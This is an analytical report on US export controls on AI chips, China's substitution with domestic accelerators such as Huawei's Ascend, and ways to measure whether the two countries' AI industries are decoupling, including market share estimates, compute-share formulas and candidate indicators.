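# Chinese AI Chip Substitution and National Compute Clusters as Early Signs of US-China Decoupling

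## AI chips, export controls and the Chinese industry they affect

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the processors used to train and run large AI models. Chinese firms design competing processors, Chinese factories make a growing share of the parts, and the Chinese government is planning a national network to link data centers across regions. These developments may be early signs of decoupling, a lasting fall in each country's dependence on the other's chips, software, cloud services and AI models.

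### The parts of an AI chip

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor specialized for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. Nvidia, the American market leader, began shipping its H100 in 2022 and has since moved on to the faster Blackwell and Rubin generations. "Chip" can mean a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished package that holds several dies.

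Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the computing behind AI, describes the parts of an AI chip package in its comparison of Nvidia with Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer. The logic die performs the calculations. Stacks of memory dies next to it, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), store the data and pass it to the logic die over thousands of very short wires. Both rest on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring. A logic die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimeters, so Nvidia joins two large ones in each Blackwell package and adds eight stacks of HBM.

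Packages also need links to one another. In an Nvidia rack of 72 Blackwell chips, each chip can send data to the others at 900 gigabytes a second, but only 100 gigabytes a second once the data leave the rack. Huawei, whose individual chips are weaker, links 384 of them at 400 gigabytes a second each and plans groups of 8,192.

The number of arithmetic circuits that fit on a die depends largely on the process node, the generation of manufacturing technology that a factory uses. Nodes have names such as 7 nm or 3 nm, which no longer refer to any single dimension of the transistor, but a smaller number still means denser circuits. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's Rubin chips, fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with 113 million for the best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker.

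The maturity of the process matters too, because a single defect can ruin a die and larger dies are more likely to have one. In an example from Epoch AI, a process that yields 70 percent good dies at the size of a phone chip (137 square millimeters) would yield about 12 percent at 800 square millimeters. At the same defect rate, about 18 percent of dies would be good at 665 square millimeters and about 35 percent at 400. Huawei reduced die size by roughly that much between its main chips of 2025 and 2026, probably to improve yield.

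### Training a model and running it

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Developers split the work across many chips, which must repeatedly combine their results, so slow links between them leave fast chips idle. According to Epoch AI, training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. They have to form a compute cluster, a set of chips connected closely enough to work on one training run.

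Running a trained model, called inference, is less demanding than training one. Each copy of the model needs only enough chips to hold its weights and answer at an acceptable speed, often a rack or less, and copies serving different users do not need to communicate. A popular service may still use many chips in total, but its operator can spread them across many sites.

Inference has two stages that depend on different parts of the chip. During prefill, the model processes the user's prompt, and arithmetic speed matters most. During decode, it produces the answer piece by piece and rereads its weights from memory for each piece, so memory bandwidth usually limits speed. A chip with modest arithmetic speed and fast memory can therefore be good at inference but poor at training. This difference between inference and training influenced the order in which Chinese companies changed suppliers.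 The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reported that some had already begun to run models on domestic chips while developers still largely preferred Nvidia's for training.

### Two measures of computing power

American export rules measure a chip's speed by its total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the rules, defines it as follows:

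TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second. The formula doubles it because the industry counts each multiply-and-add as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. Chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and multiplying by bit length puts the different modes on one scale. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16. If a chip's modes give different values, the highest one counts.

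An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, the stronger version of its 2026 flagship, performs about 1,000 trillion, so its TPP is about 8,000.

Researchers more often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), a chip's on-paper speed divided by that of one H100. The 950DT equals 0.51 H100e (1,000 ÷ 1,979), so a data center with 100,000 of them has the nominal capacity of about 51,000 H100s.

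Neither measure accounts for memory, links between chips, or software. Huawei sells a second version of the same chip, the 950PR, with the same logic but less than half the memory bandwidth (1.6 terabytes a second against 4). Both versions count as half an H100, although Huawei designed the PR for prefill alone. Weaker software also reduces how well Huawei's chips perform in practice. Programs run on Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a mature software layer, and on Huawei's through CANN, which is much less developed. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips are likely to fall further behind in use than their H100e figures suggest.

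### The Chinese firms

Huawei, best known for telecommunications equipment and phones, designs the Ascend line of AI chips. Cambricon specializes in designing AI chips. Two internet companies also design them, Alibaba through its subsidiary T-Head and Baidu through Kunlunxin. SMIC manufactures logic dies that other firms design. CXMT, the country's largest memory manufacturer, has begun to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), whose scarcity currently limits Chinese output more than anything else. The chip designers compete for CXMT's HBM. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei receives 75 percent of it in 2026 and 65 percent by 2028, as its domestic rivals expand.

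The common term "domestic chip" refers to a chip designed in China, though its parts may be made elsewhere. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix.

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips and Nvidia 5.9 million chips. The gap in computing power is much wider, at 880,000 H100 equivalents against 23 million, because the average Nvidia chip is nearly seven times as fast on paper. Huawei would produce just under 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, or about 6 percent at the ends of the confidence intervals most favorable to it. Epoch AI infers the supply of smuggled memory from jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls the result highly speculative. Its total for Huawei does agree with the company's own expectation, as reported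 by the *Wall Street Journal*, and an error in the smuggling figure would be far too small to close the gap with Nvidia.

### How the US controls work

The controls are based mainly on performance thresholds. A chip for data centers falls into the most tightly controlled class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimeters) is at least 5.92. The density test covers small, advanced chips that a buyer could otherwise combine in large numbers. The Ascend 950DT would exceed both limits, with a TPP of 8,000 on some 800 square millimeters of logic, or a density of about 10. HBM is controlled separately if its bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes a second per square millimeter, unless it is already in a package with a processor.

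A chip that crosses a threshold can still be exported if the exporter gets a license, and the outcome depends on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", officials normally refuse, while under "case-by-case review" they can decide either way. Washington can therefore loosen or tighten the controls considerably without changing the technical limits.

Other rules depend on who the customer is. American firms need a license to ship controlled goods, and some others, to foreign companies on the Entity List. Huawei has been under such restrictions since 2019, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), and SMIC is also on the list. Listing companies by name leaves gaps. The Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, gives the example of Honor, the phone business Huawei sold in 2020. The Bureau did not list Honor under its new owners, and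 the company resumed working with American suppliers. CXMT was still unlisted in September 2025 and could buy American chipmaking equipment, according to the Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

The foreign direct product rule extends American jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. In 2020 the US Bureau of Industry and Security applied it to chips for Huawei, so a Taiwanese factory using American tools needed a US license to supply the company. According to Epoch AI, Huawei got around this in 2024 by buying roughly $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo.

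Since January 2025, the Bureau has required factories and packaging firms to presume that any advanced logic chip they export is a controlled data-center chip. They can overcome the presumption if an approved designer attests to the chip's performance, or if the factory or an approved packager certifies that the chip has a low transistor count, in most cases below 30 billion.

### The controls from 2022 to 2025

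The first broad rules came on October 7, 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) imposed license requirements on advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and certain items bound for supercomputers in China. It also covered equipment for making advanced chips. The rules applied to Nvidia's A100 and H100. Because they took into account the speed of a chip's external links, Nvidia slowed the links to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

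In October 2023 the Bureau closed this route by switching to TPP and performance density. It also extended the rules to more countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they placed their orders. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has fewer processing cores than the H100 but fast memory, a combination that suits inference. Chinese developers turned to renting chips in data centers abroad. The Straits Times reports that Washington has since announced a license requirement for such rentals above a certain amount of computing power.

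The December 2024 rules targeted inputs to Chinese chip production. They restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to all of China, including HBM from South Korean makers. They also restricted more chipmaking tools and added 140 companies to the Entity List. By then Chinese firms had stockpiled, by Epoch AI's estimate, more than 10 million HBM stacks. The Bureau of Industry and Security had foreseen this kind of stockpiling. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it defended the abrupt start of the 2022 rules by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stock up on equipment and components.

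US export policy on AI chips changed several times in 2025. The outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system in January, and the Trump administration rescinded it in May. The Trump administration also stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April and reversed that decision in July, according to *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* from the trade site Built In. It granted the licenses in August on the condition that the government receive 15 percent of the proceeds. On December 8, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, for a 25 percent fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

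The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into effect on January 15, 2026. It moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The chips must undergo independent testing, and shipments to China are capped at half the volume sold in the United States. The license threshold stayed at a TPP of 4,800, but Washington was now willing to approve chips with more than four times that level. By then, Beijing was urging Chinese companies to buy domestic chips.

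### What the controls were meant to achieve

The Bureau's stated aim in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) was to restrict China's ability to buy and make high-end chips with military applications. The rules themselves mention weapons of mass destruction and surveillance, and the 2023 text adds that AI models trained on such chips can improve weapons design.

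Jake Sullivan, then national security advisor, had described a broader aim in September 2022. He said the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory. CSIS, a Washington think tank, concluded that the measures would in effect "dramatically slow, if not freeze" Chinese development. CSIS's later *Where the Chips Fall* describes them as a way to degrade China's AI capabilities over time, with less concern for the immediate effect. The Congressional Research Service also lists slowing China's efforts to build a self-sufficient chip industry as a goal.

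Success has to be measured differently for each of these aims. A military laboratory may need only a few thousand chips, which smugglers could supply even under strict export controls. A national lead in AI depends on each side's total computing power, which smuggling on that scale hardly changes. Self-sufficiency depends on whether SMIC and CXMT can obtain or replace foreign chipmaking machines.

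The last aim is also hard to reconcile with the others, because a ban on foreign chips gives Chinese designers a protected market. During the comment period on the 2022 controls, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. The Bureau replied that it shared concerns about putting American companies at a disadvantage. But China had adopted a national policy in 2014, eight years before the first broad controls, to build a world-leading industry in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030. Some substitution would probably have happened without the controls, so a rise in Chinese chip sales does not by itself show how much they added.

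## What counts as decoupling, and what makes a sign an early one

Chinese chip sales can also rise while the country's AI industry still depends on American technology. Decoupling requires that dependence to fall, and a country depends on a foreign supplier to the extent that it could not soon replace what the supplier provides. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists an estimate that China's exposure of this kind is 2.7 times the American level. The estimate covers semiconductors in general and traces chips through tables of what each industry buys from the others.

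To count as decoupling, a fall in dependence has to last, since buyers who wait out a ban for a year may return as soon as it ends. It also has to happen on both sides. If China gave up American chips while American companies came to rely more on Chinese models, dependence would only have changed direction.

Analysts use "decoupling" loosely. Bateman (2022), in *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"*, wrote that a partial decoupling was already well underway. In the foreword, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asks whether "partial" should mean cutting 15 percent of the ties or 85 percent. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking US China Decoupling in AI* (2025) divides decoupling into collaboration, dependence and divergence, which can change separately. For example, researchers can stop writing papers together while their countries' companies continue to trade. In an older interview,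 the Asia Experts Forum's *Jeffrey Ding on the Current State of US-China Technological Decoupling*, Ding saw decoupling in both governments' plans for self-reliance but not in the number of papers with Chinese and American co-authors.

*Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2026) describes a way to measure decoupling with patent citations. Let *y* be how often Chinese patents cite American patents relative to Chinese ones, and *x* be how often American patents cite Chinese patents relative to American ones. Both are 0 if neither side cites the other, and 1 if inventors cite foreign work as often as domestic work. In effect, the average of *x* and *y* measures how integrated the two systems are, and the difference measures how much more one country relies on the other. If *y* is 0.6 and *x* is 0.2, the two systems are as integrated as if both were 0.4, but China is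 more dependent on the US than the US is on China.

Integration rose steadily from 2000 to 2021, while China's relative dependence peaked around 2009 and then declined. That decline could partly reflect Americans citing more Chinese work, so it does not prove that Chinese inventors need American research less. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found little sign of decoupling in AI patents granted through 2023. But patents are slow to reflect change, and a citation to an American design does not show that the inventor buys American chips.

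### Changes that resemble decoupling

Diversification means adding suppliers or locations while keeping the old ones. The Hinrich Foundation's *What is US-China decoupling?* gives the example of "China+1" strategies, in which companies expand elsewhere without leaving China. American makers of chipmaking equipment have done something similar by manufacturing in Southeast Asia. According to a reposted news article, *China Loads Up On US Chip Tools Via Southeast Asia*, the three largest earned nearly $19 billion from China in fiscal 2025, far more than one would infer from customs records of where the shipments originated. Counting only Chinese imports from the United States would therefore overstate the separation.

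Import substitution replaces a foreign product with a domestic one, but it may only move the dependence on foreign suppliers to an earlier stage of production. Huawei's 910C, for example, relies on Taiwanese and South Korean parts. Substitution policies can even increase integration between the two countries. Han and colleagues found that companies in the sectors targeted by China's Strategic Emerging Industries initiative became more integrated with American technology, although Washington regarded the initiative as an attempt at self-sufficiency.

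A supplier's loss of market share may be even weaker evidence of decoupling. Nvidia could lose Chinese customers to AMD, another American company, and China would be no less dependent on the United States. If the Chinese market grew from one million chips to two million, Nvidia's share could also fall from 50 to 30 percent while its sales rose from 500,000 chips to 600,000.

### The layers of the AI industry

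The two countries' AI industries are connected through manufacturing tools, chips, software, cloud services, models and capital, and each connection can break separately. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) scores countries from 0 to 4 on eight layers of the AI industry. The United States leads China 3.1 to 0.9 in cloud infrastructure but trails 2.5 to 2.7 in AI models. The scores are based on market shares, so they measure competitive strength rather than decoupling. China could score high in a layer whether its industry was isolated or had many American customers.

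In semiconductors, US partners such as Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands together score 2.5, while the United States scores only 0.7. China could therefore replace American machines with Japanese ones and still be vulnerable to American policy, as long as Japan cooperated with the United States.

Software is harder to classify, because code written to run on chips from several manufacturers makes it easier both to leave Nvidia and to return. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), from the company that hosts many open AI models, reports that DeepSeek released a model in 2025 that ran on Huawei and Cambricon chips from the first day. The release included code of this kind.

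Capital can separate with little immediate effect on the other layers. A Chinese developer that lost its American investors, for example, could still run its models on Nvidia chips. Bateman lists divestment orders and limits on inbound and outbound investment among Washington's tools.

Chips and AI models are the clearest example of one layer separating while another stays connected. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) studied open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They found that developers in each country widely used the other's models even as Washington tightened its chip controls, and that Chinese and American researchers engaged with Chinese models at broadly similar rates.

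Jin and colleagues also counted forks, which are copies of a software project that programmers make to modify it. Around major American policy changes, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project for Chinese language-model projects and by 0.012 for American ones. The controls may have pushed Chinese developers toward open models, though those models were also improving quickly at the time. American patents almost never mention Chinese models, but Jin and colleagues suspect that some companies use them commercially and leave them out of patents for legal reasons.

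The two countries can also decouple in chips while staying connected through cloud services. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate by a newsletter on Chinese technology, includes a large data center project by ByteDance and the American company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. A Chinese company that cannot import the newest Nvidia chips can still use them there.

### Barred sellers and declining buyers

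American chip sales to China can fall because Washington bars them or because Chinese buyers decline the chips. In both cases, Chinese chipmakers' share of the market rises. Huawei, for example, overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of computing power by rated speed, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* attributes this to a pause in official Nvidia exports. Buyers who switched because they had no alternative might switch back once the controls end, while those who had a choice and preferred domestic chips probably would not.

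Prices can help distinguish a fall in supply from a fall in demand. If supply shrinks and demand does not, buyers bid up the chips that still get through, while a fall in demand pushes prices down. The test is imperfect because growing demand for AI raises all chip prices and stricter enforcement raises the cost of smuggling.

Four combinations of American policy and Chinese demand show how much the sales figures leave out:

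Nvidia's Blackwell chips are both barred and wanted in China. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, citing one person familiar with the matter, reports that sellers in mainland China were offering Blackwell servers for more than 20 million yuan (about $3 million) each. These are asking prices, but because legal sales are near zero, they are better evidence of demand than the sales figures.

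When Chinese developers stop wanting a chip barred by US export controls, that is evidence of decoupling only if a domestic chip has replaced it. An unwanted chip would attract no premium and few smugglers, and nobody would go abroad to rent it. Older Nvidia chips come close. ChinaTalk assumes that smugglers in 2024 mostly carried H100s and H200s because earlier generations were not worth the effort. But buyers pass over those earlier chips for newer American ones, so the low demand for them is not evidence of decoupling.

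ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion, according to a Reuters report cited by CNA. The cards are weak enough to export legally. The companies might have preferred a stronger product, but they were still willing to spend heavily on American hardware.

"The buyer" can be more than one party. Washington permits sales of the H200 and Chinese technology companies want it, but Beijing has held back most imports. Beijing's position can also change. Feng (2026) reported in *Game-changer?* that Beijing was set to allow limited purchases to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck".

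A refusal by Beijing can continue after American controls end, but not after Beijing changes its own policy. A company's preference for a better or cheaper domestic chip could survive both changes, but none of the four cases shows one. Fear of future controls complicates matters further, since a company may decline to buy only because it expects its supplier to be barred from selling. Bateman noted that foreign governments and companies were already reducing their dependence in anticipation of American restrictions.

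Even the seller's statements may not establish why chip sales to China stopped. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter ending October 25, 2026, and then stopped shipping them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* found no public explanation. Minval Politika's *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200* quotes Nvidia's interim chief executive as telling CNBC that the company no longer ships the H200 anywhere. A third explanation, unrelated to either government, may therefore be that Nvidia ended the product line.

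### What makes an indicator useful

A useful early sign of decoupling appears before dependence falls. Software adaptation should be one, because developers must adapt their software before they can move their work to domestic chips. Rising imports can also precede a separation, because companies that expect a cutoff buy more in advance. China imported more than $42 billion of chipmaking tools from Japan between 2020 and 2025, which *China Loads Up On US Chip Tools Via Southeast Asia* connects to fears of a chip war.

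Outsiders must also be able to observe the indicator. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies how much of their computing power serves Chinese companies, and none would answer. Customs data are public and sometimes reveal what traders leave out. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling.

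An early sign should be hard for governments and vendors to inflate. Beijing wants AI applications, agents and devices to reach 70 percent penetration of the economy by 2027, but Goujon and colleagues call this target vague and difficult to quantify. Local officials could probably report success without much change in use. Chip orders are more informative because buyers have to pay for them.

Finally, the indicator should discriminate, meaning that it should look different if decoupling were not happening. A likelihood ratio expresses how well it does so:

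Likelihood ratio = probability of the sign if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the sign if it is false

Suppose the hypothesis is that Chinese developers would keep choosing domestic chips if both governments let them buy what they wanted. An analyst thinks there is a 25 percent chance that this is true (the numbers here are invented). She then learns that Nvidia's sales to China fell during an American ban. Sales had a 95 percent chance of falling whether or not the hypothesis is true, so her estimate stays at 25 percent.

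Later, both governments permit sales, but developers still place most new orders with Chinese designers. She thinks this had a 60 percent chance of happening if the hypothesis is true and 20 percent if it is false. The ratio of these chances is 3, so her odds rise from 1:3 to 3:3, a probability of 50 percent.

Analysts can multiply the likelihood ratios of several signs only if the signs are independent given the hypothesis. One export ban can reduce Nvidia's revenue, raise Huawei's market share and lower recorded imports, so treating these as three separate pieces of evidence would count the ban three times.

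### The domestic share of usable computing power

Market share covers only the chips that companies buy in China. A broader measure includes everything that Chinese developers can use:

Domestic share = D / (D + L + S + R)

- D is the computing power of Chinese-designed chips.
- L is that of foreign chips imported legally.
- S is that of foreign chips smuggled into China.
- R is that of foreign chips used remotely, mostly in data centers abroad.

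All four quantities are in H100-equivalents. "Usable" excludes broken chips and those still in warehouses, such as the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. The formula counts each chip once, so a smuggled chip that a Chinese cloud company rents out is included only in S.

Changes in the foreign terms can move the domestic share as much as changes in the domestic term. Suppose D is 30, L is 20, S is 10 and R is 40, which makes the domestic share 30 percent. If Washington ended all remote access, the share would rise to 50 percent (30 ÷ 60) even though China had made no additional chips, and the total available to Chinese developers would fall by 40 percent. Anyone using the share as evidence of substitution should therefore report D and the total alongside it.

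The data for the four terms vary greatly in quality. ChinaTalk is most confident in its figure for legal imports, because the sellers are public companies, and least confident in its figure for remote access. Its central estimates put the domestic share at just under a third. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading developers do not own the chips they use, so ownership records alone are not enough to estimate R. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* covers only hardware that physically entered China.

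Measuring compute in H100-equivalents ignores software and memory, so it probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips and understates that of Nvidia's H20, which ChinaTalk considers arguably better than the H100 for inference. A share calculated for training could therefore differ considerably from one calculated for inference.

### Candidate indicators

The lead times below are rough judgments of how long before a lasting fall in dependence each indicator would move. There is no completed separation to check them against.

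| Indicator | What it measures | Likely lead time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic share of chip sales in China | Who supplies new purchases | Less than a year | Rises when Washington bars foreign sellers |
| Chinese-made content of domestic chips | Reliance on foreign dies, memory and packaging | 2 to 4 years | Outsiders need teardowns, and stockpiled parts hide current dependence |
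| Major models trained on domestic chips | Whether domestic chips can handle the hardest work | 1 to 3 years | Developers choose what to disclose |
| Software support for domestic chips | The cost of leaving CUDA | 1 to 3 years | Vendors can announce support that few developers use |
| Refusal of permitted foreign chips | Demand when Washington allows the sale | Months to 2 years | Beijing may be refusing on behalf of willing buyers |
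| Unofficial prices of barred chips | Unmet demand for foreign chips | Months | Few reliable quotes, and enforcement also affects prices |
| Capacity in the national computing network | State efforts to pool and direct computing power | 2 to 5 years | Official totals may include old or idle chips |
| New data centers seen from outside | Physical capacity under construction | 1 to 2 years | Buildings and power lines do not reveal whose chips are inside |
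| Remote use of foreign chips | Dependence that import data miss | Little or none | Cloud companies keep customer data private |
| Domestic share of usable computing power | Overall reliance on foreign chips | Little or none | Smuggling and remote access are very uncertain |
| Foreign toolmakers' revenue from China | Reliance on foreign chipmaking equipment | 3 to 5 years | Stockpiling raises sales before a cutoff and lowers them afterward |
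| Use of each other's open models | Ties between developers and researchers | Unclear | Companies may not disclose commercial use |
| Patent citations across the border | Flow of technical knowledge | None; it lags by years | Citations do not show who supplies the hardware |

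## Domestic chips' share of the Chinese market

Estimates from several research firms put Chinese designers' share of China's AI chip market in 2026 at anywhere from about half to nearly 90 percent. The firms count different chips and measure them differently, and some also forecast how many Nvidia chips the US and Chinese governments will allow into China.

### The published shares

The most detailed figures come from the market research firm IDC. It counted about 4 million accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). Nvidia shipped 2.2 million of them, AMD 160,000 and Chinese companies 1.65 million. Among the Chinese companies, Huawei shipped 812,000, about half of their total, T-Head shipped 265,000, and Kunlunxin and Cambricon shipped about 116,000 each.

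*Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026), a Reuters article in The Standard, reports IDC's next count, which covers January to June 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 of the 2.008 million accelerators in that period, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. The article gives no combined share for Chinese companies. The five Chinese companies it lists had a total of 47 percent, and all companies other than Nvidia had 66 percent. The second figure includes AMD, so the domestic share was between the two.

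The brokerage Bernstein sees a much faster decline for Nvidia. It estimates that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 66 percent in 2024 to about 40 percent in 2025, and it forecasts 8 percent for 2026. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, told the Associated Press that the company had about 95 percent before the export controls.

The Taiwanese research firm TrendForce gives the highest forecast for Chinese designers, nearly 90 percent of the "high-end" market in 2026 (*China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy*, 2026). In December 2025 it had forecast only about 50 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026).

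| Estimate | Period | Basis | Nvidia | Huawei | All Chinese designers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | 2025 | Count of cards | 55% | 20% | 41% | Khaleej Times |
| IDC | January–June 2026 | Count of accelerators | 34% | 28% | 47–66% | The Standard |
| Bernstein | 2025 | Estimate, unit not reported | About 40% | About 40% | Not reported | ABC News |
| Bernstein | 2026 | Forecast, unit not reported | About 8% | About 50% | Not reported | ABC News |
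| TrendForce | 2025 | Estimate for high-end chips | Not reported | Not reported | 45% | Tom's Hardware |
| TrendForce | 2026 | Forecast for high-end chips | Not reported | Not reported | Nearly 90% | TrendForce |

### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates differ partly because they cover different products. IDC counts accelerators in general, while TrendForce and DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher, count only high-end ones. DIGITIMES forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators in 2026, up 136 percent from 2025, which implies about 900,000 in 2025. IDC counted 1.65 million Chinese cards of all kinds that year, so the narrower definition probably leaves out close to half of them.

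A count limited to high-end chips could miss most of Nvidia's remaining Chinese business, because the cards Nvidia can still export without a license are its weaker ones. This would explain much of the gap between IDC's estimate, which gives Nvidia 34 percent of the market, and TrendForce's estimate for the same year, which leaves only about 10 percent to all foreign suppliers.

Bernstein and IDC also disagree about 2025, even though that year's sales were complete. By IDC's count, Nvidia outsold Huawei by nearly three to one, while Bernstein has them roughly level. Bernstein may have measured revenue, which could explain the difference. Huawei earned $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025, according to *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Nvidia's H20 brought in $4.6 billion in the spring of 2025 alone, according to *Data on AI Chip Sales* (You, Somala and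 Edelman, 2025), so the two companies could plausibly have earned similar amounts in China over the whole year.

Huawei's chip volume is uncertain. You et al. collected estimates for 2025 ranging from 200,000 (the US Commerce Department) to about 805,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). The Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. You et al. settled on about 800,000, close to IDC's figure.

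It is also unclear whether the shares include smuggled chips. The Standard notes that IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it counted, or whether they included the barred Blackwell-generation B200 and B300. All of the shares presumably exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which could be a large omission. After Washington moved in November 2026 to stop foreign data centers from serving Chinese customers with advanced American chips, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that Nvidia might lose $44 billion to $62 billion in revenue the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That loss would be several times Huawei's expected chip revenue for 2026.

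### What Nvidia and Huawei report

Nvidia's financial reports are hard to reconcile with IDC's counts. The company recorded no H20 sales to China in the quarter that ended in July 2025, according to Fortune (2025). In its next annual report, it described itself as "effectively foreclosed" from the Chinese data center market. It then assumed no revenue from data center processors in China in its sales forecasts for February to April 2026 and for May to July. Yet IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators in China in the first half of the year.

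Both could be right, because IDC may have included graphics cards that Nvidia does not classify as data center products, smuggled chips, or older stock that distributors had not yet delivered. Huang's remark that Nvidia had "dropped to zero" in China does not settle the matter, because he was arguing against the export controls and had reason to stress the loss.

Nvidia may also have sales in China in a quarter for which it forecast none. It also left Chinese data center processors out of its forecast for August to October 2026, then sold the $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips described earlier. Those sales were about 2 percent of its $107.6 billion in data center revenue for the quarter.

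Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, or $3 billion a quarter on average, based on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in one quarter were worth about four-fifths of that quarterly average, although Bernstein had forecast Nvidia a share of 8 percent for the year. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Nvidia has since stopped these shipments and left them out of its guidance.

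Sales also do not show how many chips are in use. The Vanguard USA relays a Reuters report of about 600,000 H200s held up in Hong Kong. Nvidia's Hopper chips have sold for an average of roughly $25,000 outside China, and at that price the quarter's $2.4 billion in revenue would cover only about 96,000 chips. Most of the chips in Hong Kong were therefore probably not part of that revenue. Nvidia may have sold them earlier or not yet recorded them as sales.

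Huawei expects its revenue to grow 60 percent in 2026, which supports at least the direction of IDC's figures, though some of that growth comes from higher prices. Tom's Hardware reports that strong demand had already raised the price of the Ascend 950PR by about 20 percent.

### From cards to computing power

A count of cards gives equal weight to chips of very different speeds. Converting IDC's 2025 count into H100-equivalents (H100e) requires the speed of each card, and Reuters did not report which models made up the total. The following example fills the gaps with assumptions:

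- Huawei's cards provide 530,000 H100e. This is the estimate of You and colleagues, who assume 600,000 of the newer Ascend 910C and 200,000 of the older 910B. Their 90 percent interval is 450,000 to 620,000.
- The other 838,000 Chinese cards are as fast as the 910B, at 0.35 H100e each. Together they provide about 293,000 H100e, which brings the domestic total to 823,000.
- An H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 0.15 H100e. AMD's 160,000 cards are as fast as H20s.

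If every Nvidia card was an H20, the foreign total is 2.36 million × 0.15, or 354,000 H100e. The domestic share is then:

823,000 ÷ (823,000 + 354,000) = 70 percent

Chinese designers would have supplied 41 percent of the cards but 70 percent of the computing power. Much of the difference comes from US export limits on chip speed, which Nvidia designed the H20 to meet.

If a quarter of Nvidia's cards, or 550,000, were as fast as an H100, the foreign total would rise to about 822,000 H100e and the domestic share would fall to 50 percent. Those cards would most likely have been smuggled, since Nvidia could not legally sell chips that fast to China in 2025. If they were B200s, at about 2.3 H100e each, the domestic share would be 35 percent.

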